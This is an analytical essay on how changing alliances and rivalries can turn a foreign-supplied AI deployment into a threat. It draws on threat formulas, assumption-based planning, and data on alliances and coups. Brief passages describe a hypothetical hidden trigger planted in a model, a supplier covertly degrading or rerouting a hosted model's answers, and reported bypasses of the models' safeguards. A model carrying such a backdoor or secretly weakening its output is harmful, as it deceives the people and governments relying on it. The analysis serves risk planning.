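# When changes in alliances or rivalries turn safe AI deployments into threats

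## What it means for a safe AI deployment to become a threat

An AI deployment is an AI system in use, together with the model, data, hardware, staff and contracts that keep it running. In many deployments, a government relies on a system provided by a company in another country. Such a system can work exactly as its makers intended and still become dangerous because relations between states have changed.

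On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the American company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both for all users, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). The models had worked the same way since their release three days earlier, but customers abroad lost them because of an order given to Anthropic. Three days is too short for anyone to have built much on a model. If the customer were a border service that had used the model for three years, there would be a serious question about when a political change turns a working system into a danger, and for whom.

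What it means for a safe AI deployment to become a threat depends on three parties. The supplier includes both the company that provides the system and the government whose laws bind it, because the company must stop serving a customer if that government orders it to. The recipient is the state that uses the system or on whose territory it runs. The third party is any other state that can attack or exploit the deployment.

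Suppose a company sells a government software that finds flooded roads, broken bridges and moving vehicles in satellite pictures. The government wants it for disaster relief. Its army could use the same software to find a neighbouring state's tanks, but the neighbour has little to fear while the two states get along. The supplier's home government is content while the recipient remains an ally. The recipient is safe while the supplier keeps sending updates and does not spy on its searches. A deployment is therefore safe for a particular party under a particular relationship, and that relationship can change.

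Wendt (1995) made this point about weapons in *Constructing International Politics*: 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than 5 North Korean ones, because the British are friends and the North Koreans are not. Wendt was arguing against theorists who explain world politics by the distribution of material power alone. He held that tanks and warheads acquire meaning for human action only through what states understand about each other, and that this understanding lasts only as long as states keep acting on it.

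### Capability times intent

The political scientist J. David Singer had put the same thought into a formula in 1958. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces a rule of thumb familiar to defence analysts, that threat equals capability times intent, to Singer's paper on threat perception and disarmament. Singer's own version was more careful:

Threat perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

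Capability and intent are both estimates, and their product is a perceived threat. The product is zero when either factor is zero, so removing either the weapons or the intent to use them removes the threat. Singer proposed removing the weapons by having states hand them over to the United Nations. Greenhough notes that the Cold War ended the other way, when the Soviet Union fell and the intent disappeared while the capability remained. Greenhough says the threat dropped to zero, which seems too strong, because the missiles were still there and a government can change its intentions much faster than it can build an arsenal.

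If capability is measured in warheads, the formula implies that Wendt's 500 British weapons can be less threatening than 5 North Korean ones only if Americans rate British hostility at less than a hundredth of North Korean hostility. Differences in intent can therefore outweigh very large differences in capability.

In the satellite software example, the neighbour estimates the recipient's capability and intent to harm it, rating capability from 0 to 10 and intent from 0 to 1. All the numbers here are invented. The software raises the recipient's capability from 4 to 8. The neighbour puts the recipient's hostile intent at 0.05 in friendly times and 0.5 after a falling-out.

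| | Friendly (intent 0.05) | Hostile (intent 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Without the AI system (capability 4) | 0.2 | 2 |
| With the AI system (capability 8) | 0.4 | 4 |
| Added by the AI system | 0.2 | 2 |

The same software, with no change to its code, adds 0.2 to the threat between friends and 2 between enemies, ten times as much. From 0.2 (friends, no software) to 4 (enemies, with software), the threat rises by 3.8. The quarrel alone would add 1.8 and the software alone 0.2. The remaining 1.8 appears only when both are present. An assessor who examines the software while the two sides are friends can observe only the 0.2 it adds then.

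A recipient can use the same calculation to rate the threat from its supplier, counting the power to withdraw the system as part of the supplier's capability. The supplier's government can use it to rate the threat from an ally that might not remain an ally.

Intent, the second factor, cannot be observed directly, and capability is a poor guide to it, since software that finds stranded villagers also finds tanks. *Building from the Brain* (Landau-Wells, 2024) gives a reason to doubt that people estimate the two factors separately. It draws on fifteen meta-analyses of brain-imaging research, which together cover more than 500 studies and 11,000 subjects, and finds that the brain activity involved in reasoning about people who mean harm is associated with distorted perceptions of how large the harm is and a stronger desire to blame and punish. If so, people who raise their estimate of hostile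 intent will also raise their estimate of capability. The neighbour in the example might rate the recipient's capability at 10 when 8 was right, and see a threat of 5 instead of 4. Landau-Wells also concludes that misreading intended harm is part of how social cognition works, and that better information will not simply correct it. Findings from individuals in a scanner may not apply well to a cabinet with an intelligence service, but they are a reason not to treat a government's estimate of hostility as neutral.

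Landau-Wells separates two meanings of "threat" that scholars often conflate: a danger that someone perceives from any source, and a statement by someone who intends harm under some condition. Only the first meaning matters for judging a deployment, because a supplier that has never mentioned withdrawing its system can still be a threat to a recipient that cannot do without it.

Accidents are a different kind of gap in Singer's formula because they need no intent. The formula gives zero when intent is zero, yet the software may still mistake a relief convoy for a column of missile launchers. *Converging Risks* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists study of AI and global security, starts its discussion of such cases with normal accident theory, which holds that accidents are to be expected in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and are so tightly linked that a failure spreads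 faster than operators can diagnose it. The study's example of runaway damage is NotPetya, malicious software that spread by itself through connected networks and disrupted organisations far beyond its original target. Whoever released it meant to harm someone, but many of the victims were bystanders. Politics still affects how states respond to an accident. A misidentified convoy leads to a phone call between friends but may lead to an alert between rivals. The hotlines and early-warning protocols of the Cold War existed to keep such misperceptions from escalating.

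Singer's formula also has no term for the condition of the party under threat. The Federation of American Scientists uses a longer formula, common in national security, in which risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. It gives the example of polio, where vaccination sharply reduced the risk, largely by making people less susceptible, even though the virus survived. For AI deployments, vulnerability mostly means dependence. A recipient that has dismissed the analysts who read satellite pictures by eye is far more exposed to a cut-off than one that kept them, even if the supplier's power and intentions are the same. The Federation warns against treating its formula as a literal equation, because adversaries adapt, weaknesses shift in response to defences, and consequences affect what people do next. This warning applies even more strongly to Singer's formula, whose scales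 have no units. The numbers above illustrate that the same system can matter ten times as much under hostility, but they cannot be used to measure any real deployment.

### Multiplying a danger and causing one

The 1.8 that appears only when quarrel and software are both present is the effect of what security analysts call a threat multiplier, something that enlarges a danger that has other causes. The phrase comes from climate policy. CNA (2007), a US nonprofit institute for security analysis, published the findings of eleven retired admirals and generals, who called climate change "a threat multiplier for instability in some of the most volatile regions". Sherri Goodman, the panel's executive director, later told the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, that the term came up early in 2007 as a play on "force multiplier". The panel wanted a term that the defence community would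 take seriously and that would also reach people outside it.

The officers focused on governments that were already weak. When food production falls, disease spreads and people move in search of scarce water, a government that is barely surviving may not withstand the strain. Drought multiplies a weakness that already exists in these cases, but the panel also expected climate change to add tension in stable regions. In 2014 the board instead called climate change a "catalyst for instability and conflict", as the sustainable development institute IISD (2014) reported. That sounds closer to a cause, although a catalyst in chemistry only speeds up a reaction that can happen anyway.

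The distinction can be applied to an AI deployment by working out what threat would remain if the system had never arrived. Without the satellite software, the hostile recipient would still have a capability of 4 and pose a threat of 2. The software doubled a threat that the quarrel had produced, so "multiplier" is the right word. The word understates the deployment's role when the threat is that the supplier will cut the system off. Before the delivery, the supplier had no system to withdraw, so its capability in this respect was zero, and no amount of ill will could have produced this kind of threat. The deployment gave the supplier a means of harm that it then had a motive to use because of the quarrel.

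A deployment can also help cause the quarrel. Wendt describes how states that build up their forces alarm others, who arm in turn, until each side defines its interests by its distrust of the other. A neighbour that sees the recipient's capability rise from 4 to 8 may also raise its estimate of the recipient's intent and start preparing, and the recipient sees those preparations. The software is then one of the causes of the reversal, and an assessor who classifies it as a "multiplier" will misidentify the origin of the danger.

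### Four routes to a reversal

A reversal is a change in political relations after which a deployment that had been safe for some party endangers it. There are four ways it can happen:

- The supplier acts against those who depend on it, by withdrawing the system or misusing its access; the US Commerce Department showed how fast the withdrawal can go when it issued the June 2026 order, reportedly after officials had found ways past the models' safeguards, as Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, wrote.
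- The recipient changes sides or loses power, and the system passes into the service of people for whom the supplier never meant it, as biometric devices did in Afghanistan in 2021.
- A third state attacks the deployment, breaks into it, or uses what it finds there against the recipient or the supplier.
- The model itself performs differently under the new conditions, for example because an enemy now hides its vehicles from software that learned to find them in peacetime pictures.

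Each case changes different terms of the formula. If an existing government turns hostile, its intent changes but its capability stays the same. If rebels overthrow that government, they gain its capability, though their intent may have been hostile for twenty years. A break-in depends mainly on vulnerability, because the deployment gives a way in to an intruder who may have been an enemy all along. A model that misses camouflaged vehicles endangers the people who rely on it even if the supplier means no harm. One event can also lead to another. After a coup, the supplier may cut off updates, and the new government may then ask a third state to maintain the system, giving that state access to everything inside.

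### Whether the deployment was ever safe

A sceptic can reply that these deployments were dangerous from the first day and that nobody had tested them. The worked example partly supports this. If, at delivery, the friendship has a one-in-ten chance of failing while the software is in use, the expected addition to the threat is 0.9 × 0.2 plus 0.1 × 2, or 0.38, nearly twice the 0.2 in the friendly column. A neighbour that wrote down 0.2 was therefore already mistaken at delivery, and the later quarrel exposed the mistake.

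The sceptic is right that the exposure was there all along, and that a foreseeable reversal is no excuse for having made no plans. But the sceptic is wrong to conclude that the deployment was never safe. Every deployment could become dangerous under some government. If that possibility made a deployment unsafe, we could no longer use the word to distinguish between a system borrowed from a close ally and the same system borrowed from an enemy. Similarly, the possibility of war between states does not make it likely at any given moment. Wendt answers an argument of this kind about war by remarking that nobody can be certain of walking to class safely either.

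The objection also treats two kinds of failure as one, though they call for different treatment. Suppose someone at the supplier has planted a hidden trigger in the satellite software that makes it ignore a certain type of vehicle. The software was unsafe on delivery, whatever anyone believed about it, and a good enough inspection would have found the trigger that day. "Untested" describes this case well. Now suppose the software is clean and the supplier fully intends to keep sending updates, but an election four years later brings in a government that forbids it. No inspection on delivery could have found a fault, because there was none, and the supplier's willingness to send updates was real until the government changed. Similarly, polio can return if a well-vaccinated country lets its vaccinations lapse, but it would be odd to conclude that the earlier generation was never protected.

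Testing looks for hidden defects, which a repair can remove for good. It can't detect a problem with a condition that still holds, so the parties have to write the condition down, judge how likely it is to last and keep checking it. The Federation of American Scientists cites former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig, who similarly calls on security planners to state their predictions openly and prepare for them to fail.

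Some features fall between the two. Many suppliers would like to be able to disable a system remotely, so that a thief or a rebel army cannot use it. If the supplier conceals the switch, the system is defective from the start. If the contract describes the switch and both governments want it, it is a safeguard while they remain on good terms. After a falling-out, the same switch is the quickest way for one government to hurt the other.

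## Listing the political assumptions and estimating how likely they are to fail

The conditions under which a deployment is safe are hard to write down, mainly because they are hard to notice. RAND, an American research institute that does much of its work for the military, developed a method for noticing them in the late 1980s, while helping the US Army plan up to thirty years ahead. The Army's planners had been extending current trends into a single likely future, but after the Soviet bloc collapsed, no single future looked likely. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) proposed starting from the plan instead of a forecast, and asking what has to be true of the world for the plan to work.

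The method has five steps. Planners identify the important assumptions, work out which of them could fail, choose signs that would warn of a failure, act to keep the assumptions true, and prepare in case they fail anyway. Planners can do the last three steps in any order, but all three depend on the list from the first two.

In an invented case, a mid-sized state has signed a ten-year contract for an AI model that supports its air surveillance and intelligence analysis. A company in a larger allied country hosts the model in its own data centres. The recipient sends its radar tracks, intercepted messages and satellite pictures there by cable, and the model returns draft intelligence reports and alerts about unidentified aircraft. The recipient has kept its radars and duty officers but has let most of its analysts go, because the model does their work faster.

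### Finding the load-bearing assumptions

Dewar and colleagues count as an assumption any assertion about the future on which an organisation's operations or plans rest, whether or not the assertion is true. They treat even "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks" as an assumption, because someone arrived at that number by indirect measurement. They worry most about judgments that an organisation has come to regard as facts, because nobody checks those. "Our ally would never cut us off" therefore belongs on the recipient's list of assumptions even if every minister believes it.

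An assumption is important, in their sense, if the organisation would have to change its plans significantly if it turned out to be false. The US Army assumed that it would fight alongside other countries' forces, and had spent a great deal of money preparing to do so. But its operations would stay the same if it had to fight a war alone, so the assumption was not important in this sense. The Army's assumption that its long-range weapons would be effective was important, because its concept for future battles would have been in serious trouble if they were not.

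Dewar's 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning*, which shares its title with the RAND report, calls such assumptions "load-bearing" and distinguishes them from vulnerable ones, which some future event could overturn. A plan for a romantic dinner depends on the other person turning up, whether the occasion is a first date or a spouse's birthday, but there is much more doubt about it on a first date. Nasty surprises tend to come from assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable.

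Many political assumptions are not written in any document. When the RAND team examined the Army's concept for future battles, it agreed with the concept's developers on 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and 8 implicit. The report prints nine of these as samples, and Dewar and colleagues judged only the implicit ones in that sample arguably important. To find implicit assumptions, they recommend looking in the plan for statements that record a choice. "We will produce the highest quality soldiers" reveals little, since no army would choose the opposite. "We will stress offensive operations" is more useful, because one can ask what about the world makes offence better than defence.

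The recipient in the example made at least two such choices. It let the ally host the model instead of paying more to run one at home, which makes sense only if the ally's permission and the cables will both last. It also dismissed its analysts, which makes sense only if any interruption will be short. Going through the contract this way produces a list like the following.

| Political assumption | What could break it | Would the recipient have to change its operations? |
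|---|---|---|
| The ally's government lets the company go on serving the recipient | An export order, a trade dispute, a new government | Yes, immediately |
| The ally's government does not use the recipient's data against it | A falling-out, or a deal between the ally and the recipient's rival | Yes, once the recipient finds out |
| The recipient's government is not overthrown | A coup, a revolution, a rebel victory | Yes, and the ally may have to act too |
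| No state able to attack the data centres, cables or accounts becomes an enemy | A new rivalry, or a war that draws the recipient in | Yes |
| The ally does not need the computing capacity for a war of its own | A war elsewhere | Yes, perhaps for months |
| The countries that the cables cross let the traffic through | A dispute with one of them | Only if there is no other route |
| The two air forces hold a joint exercise every year | Budget cuts | No |

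The last row is an assumption about the alliance. Diplomats may care about it a great deal, but the model would keep working without the exercise. Canceling the exercise might still be a warning sign that the alliance is weakening. The ally's government needs its own list, starting with the assumption that the recipient will not become hostile while it still has access to the model.

Some of these entries are embarrassing to write down. Officials in the recipient's capital will dislike circulating a paper about their own overthrow, and a paper about the ally's disloyalty could leak. Dewar and colleagues call assumptions that people know about but keep quiet "suppressed". They take no position on whether an organisation should keep them quiet, but say someone should review them periodically, in private if necessary. They also say planners should shorten the list only with the leadership or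 on its authority, since every deletion removes an option the leaders might have wanted. Dewar suggests giving the list to an outsider and describing it as all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of. In his experience, this reveals some of the most critical omissions.

A safety case, a document common in the nuclear, rail and defence industries, already contains something similar. It argues from evidence that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated operating context. For the recipient's model, the context might specify the types of radar, the volume of air traffic, the training of the duty officers and the speed of the network. If one of these changes, the argument no longer applies and engineers have to redo it. Assumption-based planning starts from the same statement of context and examines whether that context will last. Engineers could have evidence that the model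 identifies aircraft accurately, and that evidence would still be sound after the ally switched the model off. Adding a line such as "the ally's government permits the service" to the operating context would at least make clear that the safety argument depends on that permission.

### What could fail within the system's life

Dewar and colleagues call an assumption vulnerable if a plausible event could make it fail within the planning period. The period has to be set first, because every assumption is vulnerable over a long enough time. For the recipient, it should cover the ten-year contract plus the time needed to bring a replacement into service, since a cut-off in the last month would still hurt a state with no replacement ready.

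The planners then look for events that would be a change from today, could plausibly happen within the period, and would affect the plan. Dewar and colleagues warn that people, especially technical people, tend to underestimate how quickly things can change, as distinct from how quickly they will. They also warn against dismissing changes as irrelevant, as the Swiss watch industry did when it produced the first digital watch and took it for a curiosity. The ally in the example will probably hold two or three general elections in ten years. The planners can mark the first assumption in the table as vulnerable because one of those elections could plausibly produce a government hostile to the contract, even if they don't predict that it will.

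How well this method works is hard to measure. Dewar and colleagues, who invented it, admit that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method effective. Dewar points out that no one can directly count the surprises a method has prevented, so he offers cases instead. In late 2000, his team told a manufacturing company that its plans appeared to assume an endless economic boom. The head of planning was surprised but agreed to consider a downturn, and the market fell before the company had finished doing so.

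The method's larger limitation for judging a deployment is that it sorts assumptions without giving them probabilities. It can count both a coup in a stable democracy and a trade dispute with a quarrelsome ally as "plausible". To compare how likely they are, the recipient needs base rates, meaning how often such events have happened in comparable cases.

### How alliances have ended

Leeds and Savun (2006), in *Premature Alliance Termination*, studied 304 alliances between pairs of states, signed between 1816 and 1989, and followed them to the end of 2001. They excluded alliances with more than two members, so NATO is not among them, and pacts in which the members promised only not to attack each other. They recorded how each alliance ended:

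| Ending | Alliances | Share | Average life (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation: a member broke a major provision or left early | 105 | 34% | 8.8 |
| Renegotiation: the members agreed on different obligations | 75 | 25% | 14.3 |
| Fulfilment: the alliance ran to its scheduled end | 47 | 16% | 7.9 |
| Loss of independence: an outside power took over a member | 33 | 11% | 11.2 |
| No recorded ending | 44 | 15% | – |

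Of the 44 alliances in the last row, 27 were still in force in 2001, and members had replaced the other 17 with new agreements that carried the same obligations. More than twice as many alliances ended in violation as in fulfilment. The alliances that ran to their scheduled end had the shortest average life, so an alliance's age is a poor guide to how faithfully its members will honour it.

The statistical analysis covers 3,878 alliance-years, counting each alliance once for every year it was in force. Dividing the 105 violations by that figure gives a violation rate of about 2.7% a year. This rate is approximate because missing data kept 15 of the 304 alliances out of the analysis.

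Leeds and Savun reasoned that governments sign alliances they consider worthwhile, and so leave early mainly when something has changed since the signing. They therefore compared conditions in each year with those at the start. Their measure of risk is the hazard rate, which is roughly the chance that an alliance still in force ends in the next short interval. Four changes raised the hazard of an early end, whether by violation or renegotiation:

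- A change of more than 10% in either member's share of world power raised it by 88%.
- A shift of at least two points in either member's political institutions, on eleven-point scales of democracy and autocracy, raised it by 53%.
- A fall of more than 30% in the outside threat to either member raised it by 62%.
- A new alliance between either member and an outside state raised it by 226%.

The last two figures are less reliable than they look. Leeds and Savun call the 226% "probably misleading", because a state that already wants to leave an alliance may look for a new partner first. The 62% is statistically significant only at the 30% threshold of those they tried, while the result for changes in power held at every threshold from 5% to 30%. For violation alone, which the recipient should fear most, their coefficients imply larger effects from the first two changes, about 154% for power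 and 76% for institutions.

An ordinary election can change which groups in society support a government without changing the country's institutions. *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* examines this kind of change in support, using bilateral alliances between 1919 and 2001. In non-democracies, a new supporting coalition was associated with abandoning alliances early, but in democracies it made no difference. If the ally is a democracy, a change of ruling party may therefore threaten the treaty less than the recipient fears.

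The hazard of violation was 55% lower when an alliance's members were democracies, 59% lower when one was a major power and the other was not, and 62% lower when the agreement also covered non-military cooperation such as trade. The alliance in the example might have all three features. Leeds and Savun also expected close military coordination in peacetime to hold allies together, but the hazard was roughly twice as high when the level of coordination was higher. They have no clear explanation, though they suggest that ambitious agreements may collapse early because members disagree about how to carry them out, as a planned merger of the Syrian and Libyan armed forces did soon after 1980. Running one state's air surveillance from another state's data centres is also close coordination, so it may not make the alliance safer.

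None of this shows that the features themselves made the alliances more reliable. As Leeds and Savun acknowledge, allies who already trust each other may be more likely to add trade clauses. The finding about democracies is also disputed. *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, attributes reliability to the strategic situation and the opportunities to back out, and little of it to domestic institutions. The recipient would do better to ask what its ally gains from the alliance than to rely on the ally's constitution.

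The end of an alliance doesn't necessarily make a deployment fail, because the members may not become enemies. Leeds and Savun count 39 renegotiations that weakened the members' obligations, so many of the 75 renegotiations must have strengthened them. A fulfilled alliance may have ended because the threat that produced it had passed. In all these cases the company might keep serving the recipient as before.

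The opposite case is more worrying, because a supplier can restrict access while the alliance stands. The US order of June 2026 cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models without ending any alliance. Leeds and Savun would not have recorded such an event, because they treated an alliance as continuing whenever its members said it was, even after an apparent violation. Kenya, for example, took no active part when its ally Ethiopia fought Somalia in 1977–78, but Kenya and Ethiopia reaffirmed their pact afterwards, so it stayed in the data. The 2.7% therefore includes some endings that would leave a deployment unharmed and excludes cut-offs between states that remain allies. It can be a starting point for a guess about whether the supplier will withdraw, but it does not measure how often suppliers do so.

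### How often allies keep their promises in war

The recipient will need its air surveillance most in a war, so it also matters whether allies keep their promises when war comes. Estimates of how often they do range from about a quarter to about three quarters of the time. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023), a report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, states that the first two statistical studies, both from 1980, found that allies honoured 27% and 23% of commitments. Those studies measured whether states had joined their allies' wars. But many treaties apply only to particular enemies or regions, and some require no fighting, so Leeds, Long and Mitchell, in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, read the treaties and checked whether states had done what they had promised. They found that states had done so 74.5% of the time in the period up to 1945.

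*Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, 2018) extended the analysis to 2003 and found that allies fulfilled 50% of their commitments. *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025) used updated data and several coding rules, and estimated that allies fulfilled about two thirds of the alliances tested by war over two centuries.

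Most of the disagreement concerns the years after 1945. The percentages Storm reports for Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's defence alliances imply that members honoured 36 of 59 commitments before 1945 and 6 of 43 afterwards. Chiba and his co-authors also find lower reliability in the later period, especially in alliances with several members, but attribute this to a few closely related cases. When one war triggers a treaty with many members, each member that stays out of the war can count as a separate failure.

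Storm gives further reasons to distrust the low figure:

- It covers only wars between states that caused at least 500 battle deaths within a year. The only time NATO has invoked its mutual defence clause, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, does not qualify, because the attacker was not a state.
- An ally counts as helping only if it contributes 1,000 troops or suffers 100 battle deaths. Sending weapons, ships or intelligence does not count.
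- War tested only 19% of the defence alliances active between 1945 and 2003, against 53% in the earlier period. Enemies may pick on the alliances that look weak, while the strong ones deter attack and never enter the data.

By this method, the United States honoured none of its commitments after 1945, although most of its alliances have lasted. Storm notes that most US bilateral defence treaties oblige the country only to "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes". That wording could cover anything from sending an army to issuing a strong statement.

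Storm's second point matters most for the recipient in the example, which needs its ally to keep some servers running. That is far less than sending 1,000 soldiers, and an ally that stays out of the war might still do it. But the ally might also suspend the service in order to stay out. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) also puts the rate before 1945 at about 75%. It finds that major powers break their promises in war more often than other states do, apparently because doing so harms them less. An alliance between a major and a minor power may therefore survive well in peacetime, as Leeds and Savun found, even if the major power would not keep its promises in a war.

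These percentages apply only once a war has begun, so they are not annual risks. If the recipient has a 1% chance each year of a war that triggers the treaty, and the ally would abandon it in half of such wars, the annual chance of abandonment is 0.5%.

### How often governments fall

The obvious base rate for the overthrow of the recipient's government is the rate of coups. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) presents a dataset that Powell and Thyne still update. The paper defines a coup as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other members of the state elite to remove the sitting executive, and counts it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days.

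Counts of irregular removals vary between datasets. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation on irregular changes of power, reports 245 removals by coup between 1950 and 2024 in Powell and Thyne's data, and about 145 irregular exits of leaders between 1945 and 2015 in the Archigos dataset, more than half of them by coup. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, uses a broader definition and lists 472 successful coups between 1945 and early 2026, along with 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. The world has had roughly 12,000 country-years since 1950, one for each state in each year. Dividing each count of removals by that figure gives an annual chance that a government falls irregularly of about 1.2% in Archigos, 2% in Powell and Thyne's data and nearly 4% in the Cline Center's, though the periods do not match exactly.

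Few states are close to the average, because coups cluster. allAfrica's *Mali* (2026) lists the countries where soldiers have seized power since 2020: Mali, Guinea, Sudan, Burkina Faso (twice), Niger and Gabon. All six are in Africa, and four are neighbours or near neighbours in the west. A sensible estimate for the recipient would start from states with a similar government, region and recent history. That estimate might be 0.1% a year for a long-established democracy and 5% for a state that has had two coups in a decade.

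A coup also does not always end an alliance, because the new rulers may keep the old commitments. The Soviet government repudiated all of Russia's alliances in 1917, but in 1991 the Russian government promised to continue the Soviet Union's international agreements. Coup data omit lawful changes of government, even though an elected government can turn against an ally just as thoroughly.

There is no comparable count of how often new enemies arise, but Leeds and Savun's measure of outside threat can help identify possible ones. For each state, they started with its neighbours and the major powers, since these account for most conflicts. They then removed its allies and states with similar foreign policies, and added up the military and economic strength of the rest. The recipient could list its own potential enemies in the same way and ask which other states could join the list within ten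 years. The list is likely to change, because Leeds and Savun found threat levels so volatile that a low threshold would have counted most alliances as having seen a fall in threat.

### From one year to ten

A small annual risk adds up over a long contract. Let *h* be the chance that an assumption fails in any one year, given that it has held so far. It survives one year with probability 1 − *h*, and *n* years in a row with probability (1 − *h*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance that it fails at some point in *n* years is whatever is left:

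Chance of failure within *n* years = 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ

Over ten years, an annual chance of 1% becomes 9.6%, 2% becomes 18.3%, and 4% becomes 33.5%. The two guesses about coups, 0.1% and 5% a year, become 1.0% and 40.1%. An official may reasonably ignore a 2% annual chance when planning next year's budget, but not when signing a ten-year contract.

Suppose the recipient estimates that each year there is a 2% chance that the supplier imposes a restriction, a 1% chance that the recipient's own government is overthrown, and a 1% chance that a new enemy able to attack the deployment emerges. These inputs are illustrative. The 2% is a little below the rate at which allies have violated alliances, the 1% for overthrow is half the world average in Powell and Thyne's data, and the 1% for a new enemy is a guess. If the three risks are independent, the probability that all the assumptions hold for a year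 is 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 96%. The probability that they all hold for ten years is 66.8%, so the chance that at least one fails is 33.2%. Adding the three ten-year risks would give about 37%, which is too high because decades in which more than one assumption fails are counted more than once. If the recipient renews the contract for another ten years on the same terms, the chance of at least one failure over the twenty years is 55.3%.

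The assumption that these events are independent is the least believable part of this estimate. Leeds and Savun found that alliances were more likely to end early after a change in a member's institutions, and a coup usually is such a change. Suppose the supplier always cuts off a government that took power in a coup, so that coups account for half of the 2% risk of restriction. The chance of at least one failure in ten years then drops to about 26%, because the two events now happen in the same years. But the recipient now has to cope with a cut-off every time there is a coup. Failures can therefore be less likely overall but worse when they happen, so the recipient should plan for the combination as well as for each event alone.

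The formula also assumes the same risk every year. If the risk is 1% a year for the first five years and 4% for the next five, the ten-year chance of failure is 22.5%, almost the same as with a steady 2.5%. But a later failure would hurt the recipient more, because by then it has dismissed its analysts and has more to lose. The calculation also does not distinguish a two-week suspension from a permanent one. The 33.2% is the chance that at least one assumption on the list fails, and the harm depends on what each party can then do.

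Changing the inputs shows which one most needs a better estimate. If the annual risk of restriction by the supplier is 0.5% instead of 2%, the total falls to 22%, and if it is 4%, the total rises to 46%. That range is wide enough to change a decision about the contract. The recipient can use decades of records to narrow its estimate of the risk of a coup. For cut-offs among allies, it has to study what the particular supplier's government can legally order, how often that government has used such powers, and what it would gain by using them again.

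## What a supplier can do to those who depend on it

In the air-surveillance example, every radar track and intercepted message that the recipient sends to the model passes through the data centres of one company, which is subject to one government's law. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Farrell and Newman explain what a government can do from such a position.

### Watching and denying

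As networks grow large, a few points, called hubs, tend to end up with far more connections than the rest. Banks, for example, arrange international transfers through a shared messaging system, which is useful to each of them because the others are on it. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect information about what passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after a prison design that let one guard see into every cell. The state can also cut others off from the network, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect.

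To use a hub against those who depend on it, a state needs both authority over the hub and domestic laws and agencies that can make the company running it hand over information or refuse service. Farrell and Newman argue that in financial messaging, the United States and its allies could both monitor other states and cut them off, as long as the allies agreed with each other. In internet communications, the United States could monitor others without any ally's consent, but it lacked the laws and agencies to make companies shut other states out.

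They argued against liberal theorists such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who expected that interdependence would leave both sides vulnerable and that several hubs would compete. AI partly supports both views. A customer who loses one company's best model can often buy another that is nearly as good, as Keohane and Nye would predict. But many of the best models come from American companies, so a customer who switches companies may still depend on the same government.

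A supplier that hosts a model is unusually well placed to watch its users. A payment message contains an amount and the names of two banks, while a request to a model contains the question, the documents needed to answer it and often the reason for asking. The recipient's requests would show which aircraft it cannot identify and which of its neighbour's messages it can read. Encrypting the connection does not prevent this, because the model normally has to work on readable text. Some of the text also stays on the supplier's computers. Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days to study attempts to get round the model's safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). This is a sensible safety measure, but it also means that a court or agency with the right powers could ask for a month of requests.

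A company can easily deny access by disabling an account or a model. The US government's legal power to require this was less clear until June 2026. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the US Commerce Department had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in the cloud was not an export. A bill to give the department power over remote access was still pending in Congress. By Farrell and Newman's test, the institution needed for a chokepoint was missing or at least doubtful. The department then acted as if it already had the power, and the company obeyed within hours. A recipient that checks only whether its supplier's government has used a power before could miss this kind of change.

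### Degrading the service

Farrell and Newman's two effects don't cover making a service worse without cutting it off. This is easy to do with a hosted model, whereas a bank transfer either arrives or doesn't. The supplier can send a customer's requests to a smaller model, tighten the filters, or change the hidden instructions that the model receives with each request. It can do this from its own servers without hiding anything in the model's weights, the trained numbers that determine its output.

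Suppliers already weaken or reroute some answers for ordinary reasons. *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that when Anthropic released Fable 5, the model gave deliberately weakened answers to questions about building powerful AI models. Anthropic's filters also send some cybersecurity requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, though the company notifies the users affected. Nobody has shown that a supplier has secretly degraded a service to hurt a foreign government, but a supplier that can route requests by subject could also send a particular customer's requests to a different model.

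The recipient would notice immediately if the supplier denied a request, but it could detect a degraded answer only by comparing it with one it already knew to be right. Suppose the model normally identifies 95% of aircraft correctly and the supplier lowers this to 85%. If the recipient regularly submits 100 old radar tracks whose answers it knows, it should see about 85 correct instead of 95, a drop much too large to blame on chance. If the supplier lowers the rate only to 92%, the recipient needs about 380 such tracks to have an 80% chance of noticing, with a 5% false-alarm rate. The supplier might also recognise the old tracks and answer those with the usual accuracy, which would hide the change.

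### The order of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and the company gave it only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence, effective immediately, before any foreign national could access either model. This applied even to foreign nationals living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that day. Its other models stayed available.

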